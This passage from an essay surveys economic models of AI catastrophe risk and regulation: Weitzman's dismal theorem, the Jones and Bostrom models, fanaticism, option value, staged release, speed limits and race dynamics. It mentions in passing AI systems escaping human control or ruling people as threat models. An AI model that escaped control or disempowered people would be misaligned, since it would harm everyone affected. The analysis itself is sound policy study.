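Economic theory also gives reasons to doubt the highest estimates. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that even a superintelligent system with no concern for people might trade with them or tax them rather than destroy them. In the model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot flee to a rival system, and the system cares little about its future income. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people will keep producing something the system wants and cannot make more cheaply itself. Rule by such a system would also count as disempowerment in the 2023 survey, even if everyone survived.

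A forecast of catastrophe may be low because it already assumes regulation. Some of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and the median expert saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. Williams's 70 per cent, by contrast, assumes no regulation. A cost-benefit test of a limit on AI needs the risk without that limit, so a forecast that assumes governments will step in is too low to use.

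### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that when probabilities are this uncertain, a very small chance of an extreme outcome can dominate the total. His "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), concerns how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption for certain in the future.

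An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little. Economists often assume that its worth is proportional to *C*^(−*η*), where *C* is future consumption as a share of today's and *η* measures aversion to risk. With *η* = 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Suppose that each further halving is a third as likely as the one before. Each then contributes 4/3 as much to the expected value as the previous one, so worse outcomes count for more and the total grows without limit. If each halving were instead a tenth as likely as the one before, it would contribute only 4/10 as much, and the total would be finite.

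In general, suppose that for very small *c* the probability of ending up below *c* is roughly

P(*C* < *c*) ≈ *k* × *c*^*a*,

where *k* is a constant and a smaller *a* means a fatter tail, that is, a greater chance of extreme outcomes. The expected value of *C*^(−*η*) is infinite whenever *η* is at least as large as *a*. Weitzman argued that limited data produce fat tails almost automatically. Even if growth follows a normal bell curve, people must estimate the spread of that curve from a finite number of observations, and their uncertainty about the spread fattens the tails. In his model the tail is so fat that any positive *η* makes the expected value infinite.

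William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result depends on special assumptions. The tail has to stay fat all the way to zero consumption, and the value of an extra unit of consumption has to rise without limit along the way. People would then give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of utter destitution, but they routinely accept small risks of terrible outcomes. The same reasoning would justify almost unlimited spending to guard against asteroids and every other hazard with a fat tail, which no government could afford. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally and capped the loss using the value people place on their lives, but he found that the answer depended heavily on the cap.

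I think Nordhaus's reply is stronger for AI than for climate change, because the infinity in the theorem comes from scenarios in which people survive on almost nothing.

Extinction would end a finite number of lives, and governments already put a finite price on lives, so the loss is finite. Weitzman's argument is still a reason to put little trust in a cost-benefit calculation that leaves out the worst cases for lack of data.

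### What growth and longer lives are worth

Once the loss is finite, a government can weigh it against what AI might add. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year that it runs, but carries a chance *δ* of extinction each year. If *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

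*v* < *g*/*δ*.

American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 6, and a year of 10 per cent growth justifies a risk of up to about 1.7 per cent. People should therefore run the AI if the risk, *δ*, is 1 per cent and shut it down at once if it is 2 per cent. Jones made up both values to illustrate how sensitive the answer is to *δ*.

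How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less to wellbeing as they get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility, and Jones writes it as *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4 per cent.

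In a second model, all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year.

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

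When *γ* is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little for people who already live well. That ceiling does not limit the benefit of living longer. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, which offsets a large risk of early death. At a *γ* of 2, a 5 per cent risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey, would be slightly too high if AI brought only growth, but easily acceptable if it also doubled lifespans. Disagreements about AI policy may therefore depend less on how dangerous people think AI is than on how much they expect it to extend lives.

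Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also ends all later generations, will want lower limits. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while the technology becomes safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to allow pauses, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that pausing was worthwhile in some cases the original results had missed.

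### Bostrom's argument for a short pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes longer lives the centre of the argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone alive will die of something. He deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

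(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

Waiting is usually better than either extreme if the risk is high and falling. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at 2.5 per cent a year. Let *p*₀ now stand for the risk of an immediate launch, *r* for the rate at which the risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the death rates before and after a successful launch. The best waiting time is

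*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the results are as follows.

| Risk of launching now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 18.6% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 18.6% |
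| 99% | 15.9 years | 18.6% |

In the first two rows, a year's delay would lose more life to ordinary deaths than safer technology would save. At a 20 per cent risk, it is worth waiting about eight months. At 50 per cent the wait is over nine years, but going from 80 to 99 per cent adds only about two more, because research at this rate removes a great deal of risk in a decade. In the last column, every delayed launch takes place at a risk of 18.6 per cent, the point at which another year of research would no longer save more life than the delay would lose. If research removed only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the best choice at a 50 per cent risk of extinction would be to launch immediately.

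Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. He expects it to speed up once people have the finished system to study, and to slow down after the easier problems are solved. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

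Critics object most strongly to counting only existing people. They argue that this settles the answer in advance, and that even existing people care about their grandchildren and about whether humanity has a future. Under the formula, such concern could lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cut the risk at launch from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. This assumes that the initial risk is 50 per cent, that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of later generations. Bostrom replies that governments do far more for living citizens than for distant generations, and that it is useful to work out what one moral outlook implies even if nobody should rely on it alone.

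Other objections concern the outcomes Bostrom compares. Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, so people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom considers this only as a variation on his main calculation. A few powerful people might keep the benefits for themselves, or use the technology to inflict fates worse than death. Bostrom also allows the risk to be read as the share of people who die. His arithmetic then has the ugly implication that killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would roughly break even.

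### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Counting future generations fills the most obvious gap in Bostrom's paper but creates another problem. Suppose that 10 million billion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A measure with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would then save 10,000 lives on average, and a government that maximised expected value would prefer it to a health programme certain to save 9,000. Philosophers call this fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, a large enough prize makes the gamble better.

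Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with magic. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger only has to raise the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out the choice in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Someone might be offered a series of swaps, each of which makes a prize vastly larger but reduces the chance of winning it by 1 per cent of its current level. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after a thousand of them the chance of winning is about one in 23,000. To avoid this outcome, a person must either refuse an enormous gain at some point because of a slight increase in risk, or deny that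 a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), concludes that accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it.

A practical alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result depends on how one divides up the risk. If a regulator ignored any risk below one in a million, a developer could carry out a thousand training runs, each with half that risk, and the total risk would be about one in 2,000.

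The worst feature of fanatical reasoning for AI policy is that both sides can use it. Someone who wants faster development can point to a one-in-a-trillion chance that earlier superintelligence would stop an asteroid or a plague from ending humanity. The decision then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either. Making the stakes infinite doesn't help, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. Jones's second model gives both extreme answers under different assumptions. If *γ* is 1 or less and AI brings infinite consumption, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. If *γ* is above 1, people give the distant future full weight, and AI does not lengthen lives, no risk is acceptable. To this extent, Winter and Bullock are right to doubt appeals to infinite loss.

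### The case at ordinary probabilities

Supporters of oversight can make their case without giving any weight to future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks only what people should pay for their own safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

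In the full model, safety spending may achieve little. In the baseline case the risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is still to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk at random from between 0 and 2 per cent and varying the other main assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very low or the spending was ineffective.

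With the other baseline values unchanged, the model supports no spending once the ten-year risk falls below about 0.24 per cent. The 2026 panel's estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. If the risk rises evenly between the experts' figures for 2030 and 2050, it reaches about 0.8 per cent by 2036. That would justify heavy spending if the catastrophe killed nearly everyone. If it killed only a tenth of humanity, each person's risk would be about 0.08 per cent, too low to justify any. Under the model's assumptions, the sceptics who put the risk at 0.12 per cent by 2100 can therefore reject large safety budgets, though even modest concern for later generations would lower the threshold.

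Spending on safety is easier to justify than a halt to development, because it does not sacrifice the benefits of AI. In Jones's first model, a year of 10 per cent growth was worth a 1.7 per cent risk of extinction. A halt that gave up a year of such growth would therefore have to reduce the risk by at least 1.7 percentage points. If the total risk is 2 per cent, the halt would have to remove almost all of it, but if the risk is 20 per cent, removing less than a tenth would be enough. The required reduction would be larger if AI's medical benefits were greater, and smaller if growth were slower. If AI added only one percentage point to consumption in a year, a reduction of about 0.17 points would justify giving up that gain.

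Testing and incident reporting need to reduce risk by much less to be worthwhile. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting each person's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 per person, or a little over 1 per cent of GDP a year for a decade. Inspections of a few large developers would cost a tiny fraction of that unless they seriously delayed useful products. This kind of oversight is justified at probabilities of catastrophe that most of the panel would accept, provided it reduces the risk. Justifying a long international halt requires either a much higher estimate of the danger or much greater concern for people who do not yet exist.

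## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting to learn

Governments can often postpone a decision about AI, and they may know more by the time they make it. A cost-benefit test leaves this out, because it treats the decision as if a government had to make it once, with the evidence it has that day. Waiting is most useful when one of the options is irreversible. A government that holds back a safe AI system can release it a year later, but it may be unable to withdraw a dangerous system after releasing it. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping such choices open.

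### How option value arises

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the value of waiting to learn before developing natural land. Henry (1974) showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages take irreversible steps too readily. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give a simple two-period derivation of the value of waiting.

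Suppose that a government can dam a valley this year or next year, and that nobody can restore the valley afterwards. If the government builds now, the dam brings a benefit *B* in the first year. From then on the dam is worth *G* if the valley proves unimportant, but causes a loss *L* if the valley proves to contain something valuable, such as a plant with medical uses. The chance of the loss is *p*, and the government will learn the truth before next year. Building now is worth

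*B* + (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

A government that waits will build only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

(1 − *p*) × *G*.

Waiting is therefore better whenever

*p* × *L* > *B*.

A government that waits still receives the later gain *G*, so the choice depends only on whether the first year's benefit exceeds the expected loss from a mistake that nobody can correct.

A government that overlooked the coming news would put too low a value on waiting. It would expect to choose next year with the knowledge it has now, and would value waiting at (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*, or at zero if that figure is negative. The amount it leaves out is

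min [*p* × *L*, (1 − *p*) × *G*],

which environmental economists call the quasi-option value. It is never negative, so in this model the prospect of learning never weakens the case for waiting. It can still be too small to settle the matter. As Fisher and Hanemann point out, Arrow and Fisher never denied that some irreversible steps are worth taking at once.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose an advanced system is worth 100 if safe and −400 if dangerous, the chance of danger is 10 per cent, and a delay cuts both values by a tenth. These invented numbers give the following results.

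| Choice | What follows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | The government takes the risk as it stands | 50 |
| Wait | The truth comes out | 81 |
| Wait | Nobody learns anything | 45 |
| Release a tenth first | Harm is in proportion, and the truth comes out | 77.9 |
| Release a tenth first | Even the small release causes the full harm | 41.9 |

Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400, or 50. If waiting reveals whether the system is safe, the government deploys it only if it is, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 90, or 81. If waiting reveals nothing, the delay reduces the expected value of deployment from 50 to 45. The quasi-option value is the difference between 81 and 45, or 36.

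If a small release does harm in proportion to its size, it immediately adds 5, a tenth of the 50 expected from deploying everything at once. The remaining nine tenths follow only if the system proves safe, and add 0.9 × 0.9 × 90, or 72.9. The total of 77.9 is almost as good as waiting to learn whether the system is safe. But if the small release can cause the full loss of 400, the total drops to 41.9. This is worse than deploying everything at once, because the small release postpones most of the benefits without protecting against the loss.

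Waiting does not have to reveal everything to be worthwhile. If tests during the delay would catch a dangerous system with probability *d*, waiting is worth 45 + 36*d*, which exceeds 50 once *d* is above about 14 per cent, so a delay would be worthwhile even if the tests missed six out of seven dangerous systems. But if the chance of danger were below about 2.4 per cent, the government should deploy now, even if waiting would reveal for certain whether the system was dangerous, because the certain loss from delay would exceed the expected loss it avoided.

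### When better information calls for less caution

The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting to know more later does not always give a government reason to be more careful now. Let *x* be the size of a first step, *m* the belief people will later hold about the chance of danger, and *J*(*x*, *m*) the best result they can still achieve from that point. Whether the government should be more careful depends on ∂*J*/∂*x*, the effect of a slightly larger first step on that best result.

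Better information spreads out later beliefs, moving *m* from 10 per cent towards 0 or 100. If ∂*J*/∂*x* is a concave function of *m* (its graph bends downwards), this spreading lowers the derivative's average value and makes the best first step smaller, as in the dam example. If the graph bends upwards, the best first step becomes larger. If it does neither, the general theory doesn't determine whether the best first step becomes smaller or larger.

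When a safeguard is costly, the prospect of learning more can justify less caution now. Suppose that a loss of 400 may occur next year, again with a probability of 10 per cent, and that a safeguard would prevent it. The safeguard costs 30 if the government orders it now and 35 if it orders in a hurry next year. If the government will learn nothing before then, it should order now, since 30 is less than both 35 and the expected loss of 40. If it will learn in time whether the danger is real, it should wait and order only if it is, at an expected cost of 3.50.

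Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose consumption may do damage later, as burning fuel does. They found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies more prevention now only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. If *u* is the wellbeing that people get from consumption, the condition is

−*u*‴/*u*″ > 2 × (−*u*″/*u*′).

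Two effects compete in this model. Better information will let people respond well later, so they can take more risk today. It will also make their later choices vary more with what they learn, which leads prudent people to hold something back now. With the curvature *γ* that Jones used in his models of AI risk, the second effect is larger only if *γ* is below 1. Jones's table of acceptable extinction risks uses only values above 1, at which the expectation of better science would call for less restraint today. However, people in this basic model can make up for consuming too much now by consuming less later, and an irreversible mistake would prevent them from doing so.

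In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich separate the effects of irreversibility, prudence, and ambiguity aversion (a dislike of gambles with unknown odds). Any of the three may support early precaution, but expecting to know more in a year is not a sufficient argument by itself. A government that could still act on what it learns might reasonably allow more AI deployment now, but it should allow less if deployment would take away its chance to act.

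### Deployment and regulation can both be irreversible

People who fear advanced AI point out that nobody can recall a model that users have copied or a system that has escaped human control. Opponents of regulation reply that rules are hard to repeal and that some of the benefits they prevent are lost permanently. For example, a patient who dies while a government holds back a useful system cannot benefit from its later approval. The OECD makes a similar point about environmental policy, which may preserve irreplaceable benefits but may also commit money to equipment with only one use. Delaying deployment and delaying regulation therefore both have option value, because each keeps a choice open, but a policy that preserves one option may eliminate the other.

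In the invented AI example, suppose there is a chance *s* that a temporary halt becomes permanent even though the system is safe. Waiting to learn whether the system is safe is then worth 81 × (1 − *s*), and deploying now is better if *s* is more than about 38 per cent. If regulators could instead recall a dangerous system before it did more than a tenth of the harm, deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40, or 86, which is more than any of the other choices.

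Extinction is permanent, while a parliament can repeal a bad rule, even if slowly. This difference is a reason for caution about the very worst outcomes, but a much weaker one for ordinary harms, where a mistaken rule and a mistaken release may be about equally hard to correct. It also suggests making both kinds of mistake easier to undo, for instance by giving a halt an expiry date or by building the institutional capacity that Winter and Bullock want.

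### Learning by waiting

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whether people learn anything during it, and economists who have modelled AI disagree on this. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn simply as time passes, and they conclude that adoption should be gradual. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

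Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If *μ* is the current probability that there is a disaster in store and *λ* the rate at which such a disaster would arrive, the belief falls at the rate

*λ* × *μ* × (1 − *μ*).

A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output exceeds the expected loss. Let *N* and *O* be the sector's output with the new and the old technology, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ their growth rates, *ρ* the rate at which people discount the future, *η* the chance of being unable to switch back, and *δ* the damage as a multiple of *N*. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, the condition is

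*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) × *N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The term *μλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracketed term is the resulting loss, which equals the value of returning to the old technology plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. Sectors where misuse would do the least damage should therefore switch first.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that would take 20 years on average to become apparent and would cause damage of one to five times a sector's output. They also assume that half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new one grows at 3.8 per cent.

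In the model, a better technology spreads more slowly for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible harm grows faster too. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few decades gives up relatively little of it. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the benefit. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, finds a related effect within a single firm, which may delay full deployment because a system installed today would capture only part of later improvements.

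The timetable is long largely because the model assumes that knowledge arrives slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of disaster has fallen only from 20 to about 8 per cent. If a disaster would occur within two years on average, the same formula gives adoption by every sector in under 13 years at either growth rate. Nobody knows whether this faster pace of learning or the model's slower one is closer for AI. The model is therefore better evidence for adopting AI gradually, with the most dangerous uses last, than for any particular number of years.

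Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax slows adoption but cannot correct the order in which sectors adopt if the uses that harm society most are not the ones that harm firms most. They suggest regulators could hold back the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until a disaster looks sufficiently unlikely.

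### Learning by doing

People learn much less from delaying a technology if they can discover its harms only by using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this possibility with two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

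Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in each period, *D* the damage if AI is harmful, *μ* the chance that it is, and *β* the weight that people give to the second period. If regulators can withdraw a harmful system after the first period, full adoption at the start is worth

*b* − *μD* + *β*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

To match the earlier example, let *b* be 100 and *D* be 500, so that a harmful system has a net value of −400, and let *β* be 0.9. Adoption is then worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent without learning, or below about 32 per cent with it. A government that puts the chance of harm between those figures should accept an expected loss in the first period in order to learn.

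The conclusion changes if adoption is irreversible. In the table, a regulator is optimistic if it would adopt AI on present evidence and pessimistic if it would not. The entries show how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period.

| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
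| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they often do for medicines, but less well when harm depends on how people react. A test of an AI tutor, for example, may show that pupils can cheat with it but not how schools and pupils will adapt over several years. This argument is good for education or social media but much weaker for a system that might cause an irreversible catastrophe. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation.

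Fisher and Hanemann had already considered a similar dispute about land. They agreed that if people can learn only by developing, the case for some development becomes stronger. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth exploiting. But biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann concluded that one has to ask in each case whether the information can come only from development, and how much development is necessary to get it.

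*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes learning from a limited release. In its model, a developer can first give an AI system to a small group of users, and the chance of discovering the system's effects rises with the size of the group. The first users add the most to that chance, so some testing is worthwhile whenever full release looks too risky. In the earlier example, if a release to 1 per cent of users revealed the truth and caused only 1 per cent of the harm of a full release, the plan would be worth 80.7, almost the same as waiting for a free answer. Guerreiro and colleagues regard Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a test.

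Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why a tax on harm may not be enough. If regulators charge developers for damage after it occurs, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. A regulator could correct for this with a tax in advance, but it would have to know what each developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. They therefore prefer approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system needs a limited test, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it.

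Their approach depends on being able to withdraw the system after the test. If the release is irreversible, the test results come too late to affect the decision. A trial with a few thousand monitored users may meet this requirement. Publishing a model for anyone to download does not, even if few people download it at first, and neither does a trial of a system that could escape from it.

### The case for a technology speed limit

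People learn about most technologies both as time passes and as they use them. Some knowledge may require both time and scale, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning through time and through use. In its model, a single firm chooses the scale of a technology in each period. Scale can mean how far the firm has developed the technology or how widely it has deployed it, and it can rise or stay level but never fall. The technology is either good or bad, and as its scale grows, society gains more if it is good and loses more if it is bad.

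The firm is more willing to take risks than society is. If society's payoff is *v*, the firm's payoff is *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing function that curves upwards. This describes a firm that captures an outsized share of the gains if things go well, or suffers less than everyone else if they go badly.

The regulator doesn't know how much the firm knows or will discover, except that it knows at least as much as she does. She also doesn't know how far its interests depart from society's. She can tax or forbid particular scales and growth paths. Koh and Sanguanmoo use maximin to choose her policy, looking for the one with the best worst-case outcome for society across the kinds of firm she might face.

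The policy they arrive at is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far she would expand the technology in each period if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. Call that scale *c*ₜ, and let *l*ₜ be the scale the firm chooses. The charge on the firm is then

0 if *l*ₜ ≤ *c*ₜ, and infinite if *l*ₜ > *c*ₜ.

In each period, the firm may grow freely up to the new cap but not beyond it. The regulator can raise the cap quickly after good news and holds it where it is after bad news. She cannot lower it, because by assumption nobody can reverse past growth.

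According to the first theorem, no other policy gives society a better guarantee. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator's best option is to control the technology herself, and the cap achieves the same result. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the cap, but only when its private information, or the chance of learning more, makes expansion unattractive even to a firm that likes risk. Society likes the risk less, so it is then at least as well off with the slower path.

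In the earlier example, suppose that waiting reveals nothing, that a tenth of full scale is the smallest release that reveals whether the system is safe, and that harm is proportional to scale. The regulator caps the first release at a tenth and lifts the cap if the system proves safe, which guarantees an expected value of 77.9. If the firm privately knows whether the system is safe and would not release a dangerous one, the expected value rises to 81.9, without the regulator having to find out what the firm knows.

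A policy may look good at the start but later give the regulator a reason to abandon it, and a firm that foresees this will act accordingly, perhaps by slowing down or speeding up to influence the next rule. In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with the best guarantee that avoids this problem. Other policies can match its guarantee at the outset, but the regulator could later improve on them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), their earlier paper, assumed that learning came only from use and recommended a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard quota on experimentation.

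These strong results rest on assumptions that may fail for AI. To work out her own path, the regulator needs a starting probability that the technology is bad and a value for each outcome, and people cannot agree on either. The guarantee therefore covers deep uncertainty about the firm but not about AI itself. Two regulators who disagree about the danger would both adopt a speed limit, but one might permit growth that the other would forbid.

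The regulator must also be able to observe scale. Computing power is relatively easy to measure, but developers can make a system more capable with better algorithms and no extra computing power. The number of users is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is when a company runs it only internally. Enforcement is also difficult, because real penalties are finite and a company that expects an enormous prize might break the cap and pay the penalty. Any law to limit the pace of AI development would have to solve these problems. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit, at what level, and how to enforce it.

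Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that a strict limit is already due. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models was premature, because more powerful systems have since caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That is reasonable for the systems already built, but the lack of harm so far is weaker evidence about much more capable ones, since it is reassuring only if the danger would have appeared by now. Slower growth would also leave more time for safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo can add this research to their model without changing its main result.

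### How a race destroys the value of waiting

The assumption of a single firm matters most, because waiting keeps a choice open only if nobody else makes it first. Return to the example in which waiting for the truth is worth 81 and deploying now is worth 50. Suppose that a rival deploys during the wait with probability *r*, keeps the whole benefit if the system is safe, and exposes everyone to the harm if it is not. The developer that waited then faces an expected loss of 40 and no prospect of a gain, so waiting is worth

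(1 − *r*) × 81 − *r* × 40.

Once *r* exceeds about 26 per cent, this is less than 50, and a developer that would have preferred to wait should deploy.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the argument further with a model based on real options, the application of option value to business investment. Two players, which could be states or companies, race to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let *V* be the prize, *π* the chance that the system is safe, *D* the loss to each player if it is not, and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

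*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and coming second is worth

−(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player therefore prefers to deploy first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. With a 90 per cent chance of safety, a loss of 400 to each player and a deployment cost of 10, this threshold is about 11. But the winner's expected payoff is negative for any prize below about 56, and the players' combined expected payoff is negative for any prize below 100. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, those two figures would rise to 100 and about 189, while the threshold for racing would stay at about 11. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss to themselves the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

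Concern about safety can speed up the race further. Suppose a developer believes its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent. It expects deploying first to reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, a benefit it values at 40. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so it would race even if the prize were zero. If each developer believes its own system is the safer one, both will hurry to deploy first to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

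Catastrophe cancels out of the comparison in Tan's model because each player chooses between deploying first and watching the other deploy, with no option of joint restraint. If both could hold back, catastrophe would count heavily against deployment, because restraint would avoid it. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's model also doesn't assign an explicit value to the option to wait. It explains why players stop waiting once they are convinced that a rival won't wait, but it doesn't show whether the leading AI developers have reached that point.

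Tan suggests restoring the value of waiting by making victory less valuable or unsafe deployment more expensive. With the numbers above, a treaty that guaranteed the second player about 44 per cent of the prize would raise the threshold for racing from 11 to 100, the level at which deployment benefits the two players together. A penalty on the deployer could do the same if it equalled twice the loss from global catastrophe, but Tan accepts that no company or state could post such a sum. Smaller penalties would still narrow the gap between the threshold for racing and the level at which deployment benefits both players together.

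Tan would rather set the loser's share too high than too low, arguing that the losses from delay are finite and recoverable. Deaths during a delay, however, are not recoverable. Tan also cites Gollier and colleagues in support of strong precaution but does not mention their condition about prudence. The preference for a margin of safety is easier to defend by pointing to the size of the possible catastrophe.

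Inspections could help as well. A developer that can see its rival is years from deployment has no reason to rush and can return to considering whether its own system is safe. Near the end of the race, however, a developer that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

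## How rules can be built to change as evidence arrives

A regulator who caps AI growth and raises the cap after good news has to decide beforehand what counts as good news. Legislators who prefer staged rules have a similar task, because those rules tighten only if someone notices a warning sign and has the power to act on it. Planners in defence, energy and water management have dealt with such problems for decades, and two of their methods are useful here. Robust decision making helps planners find where a policy would fail, and dynamic adaptive policy pathways help them decide in advance what should replace it.

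### Robust decision making

In April 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who built computer simulations of combat to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight rather than predictions. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to use models even when nobody trusts their predictions.

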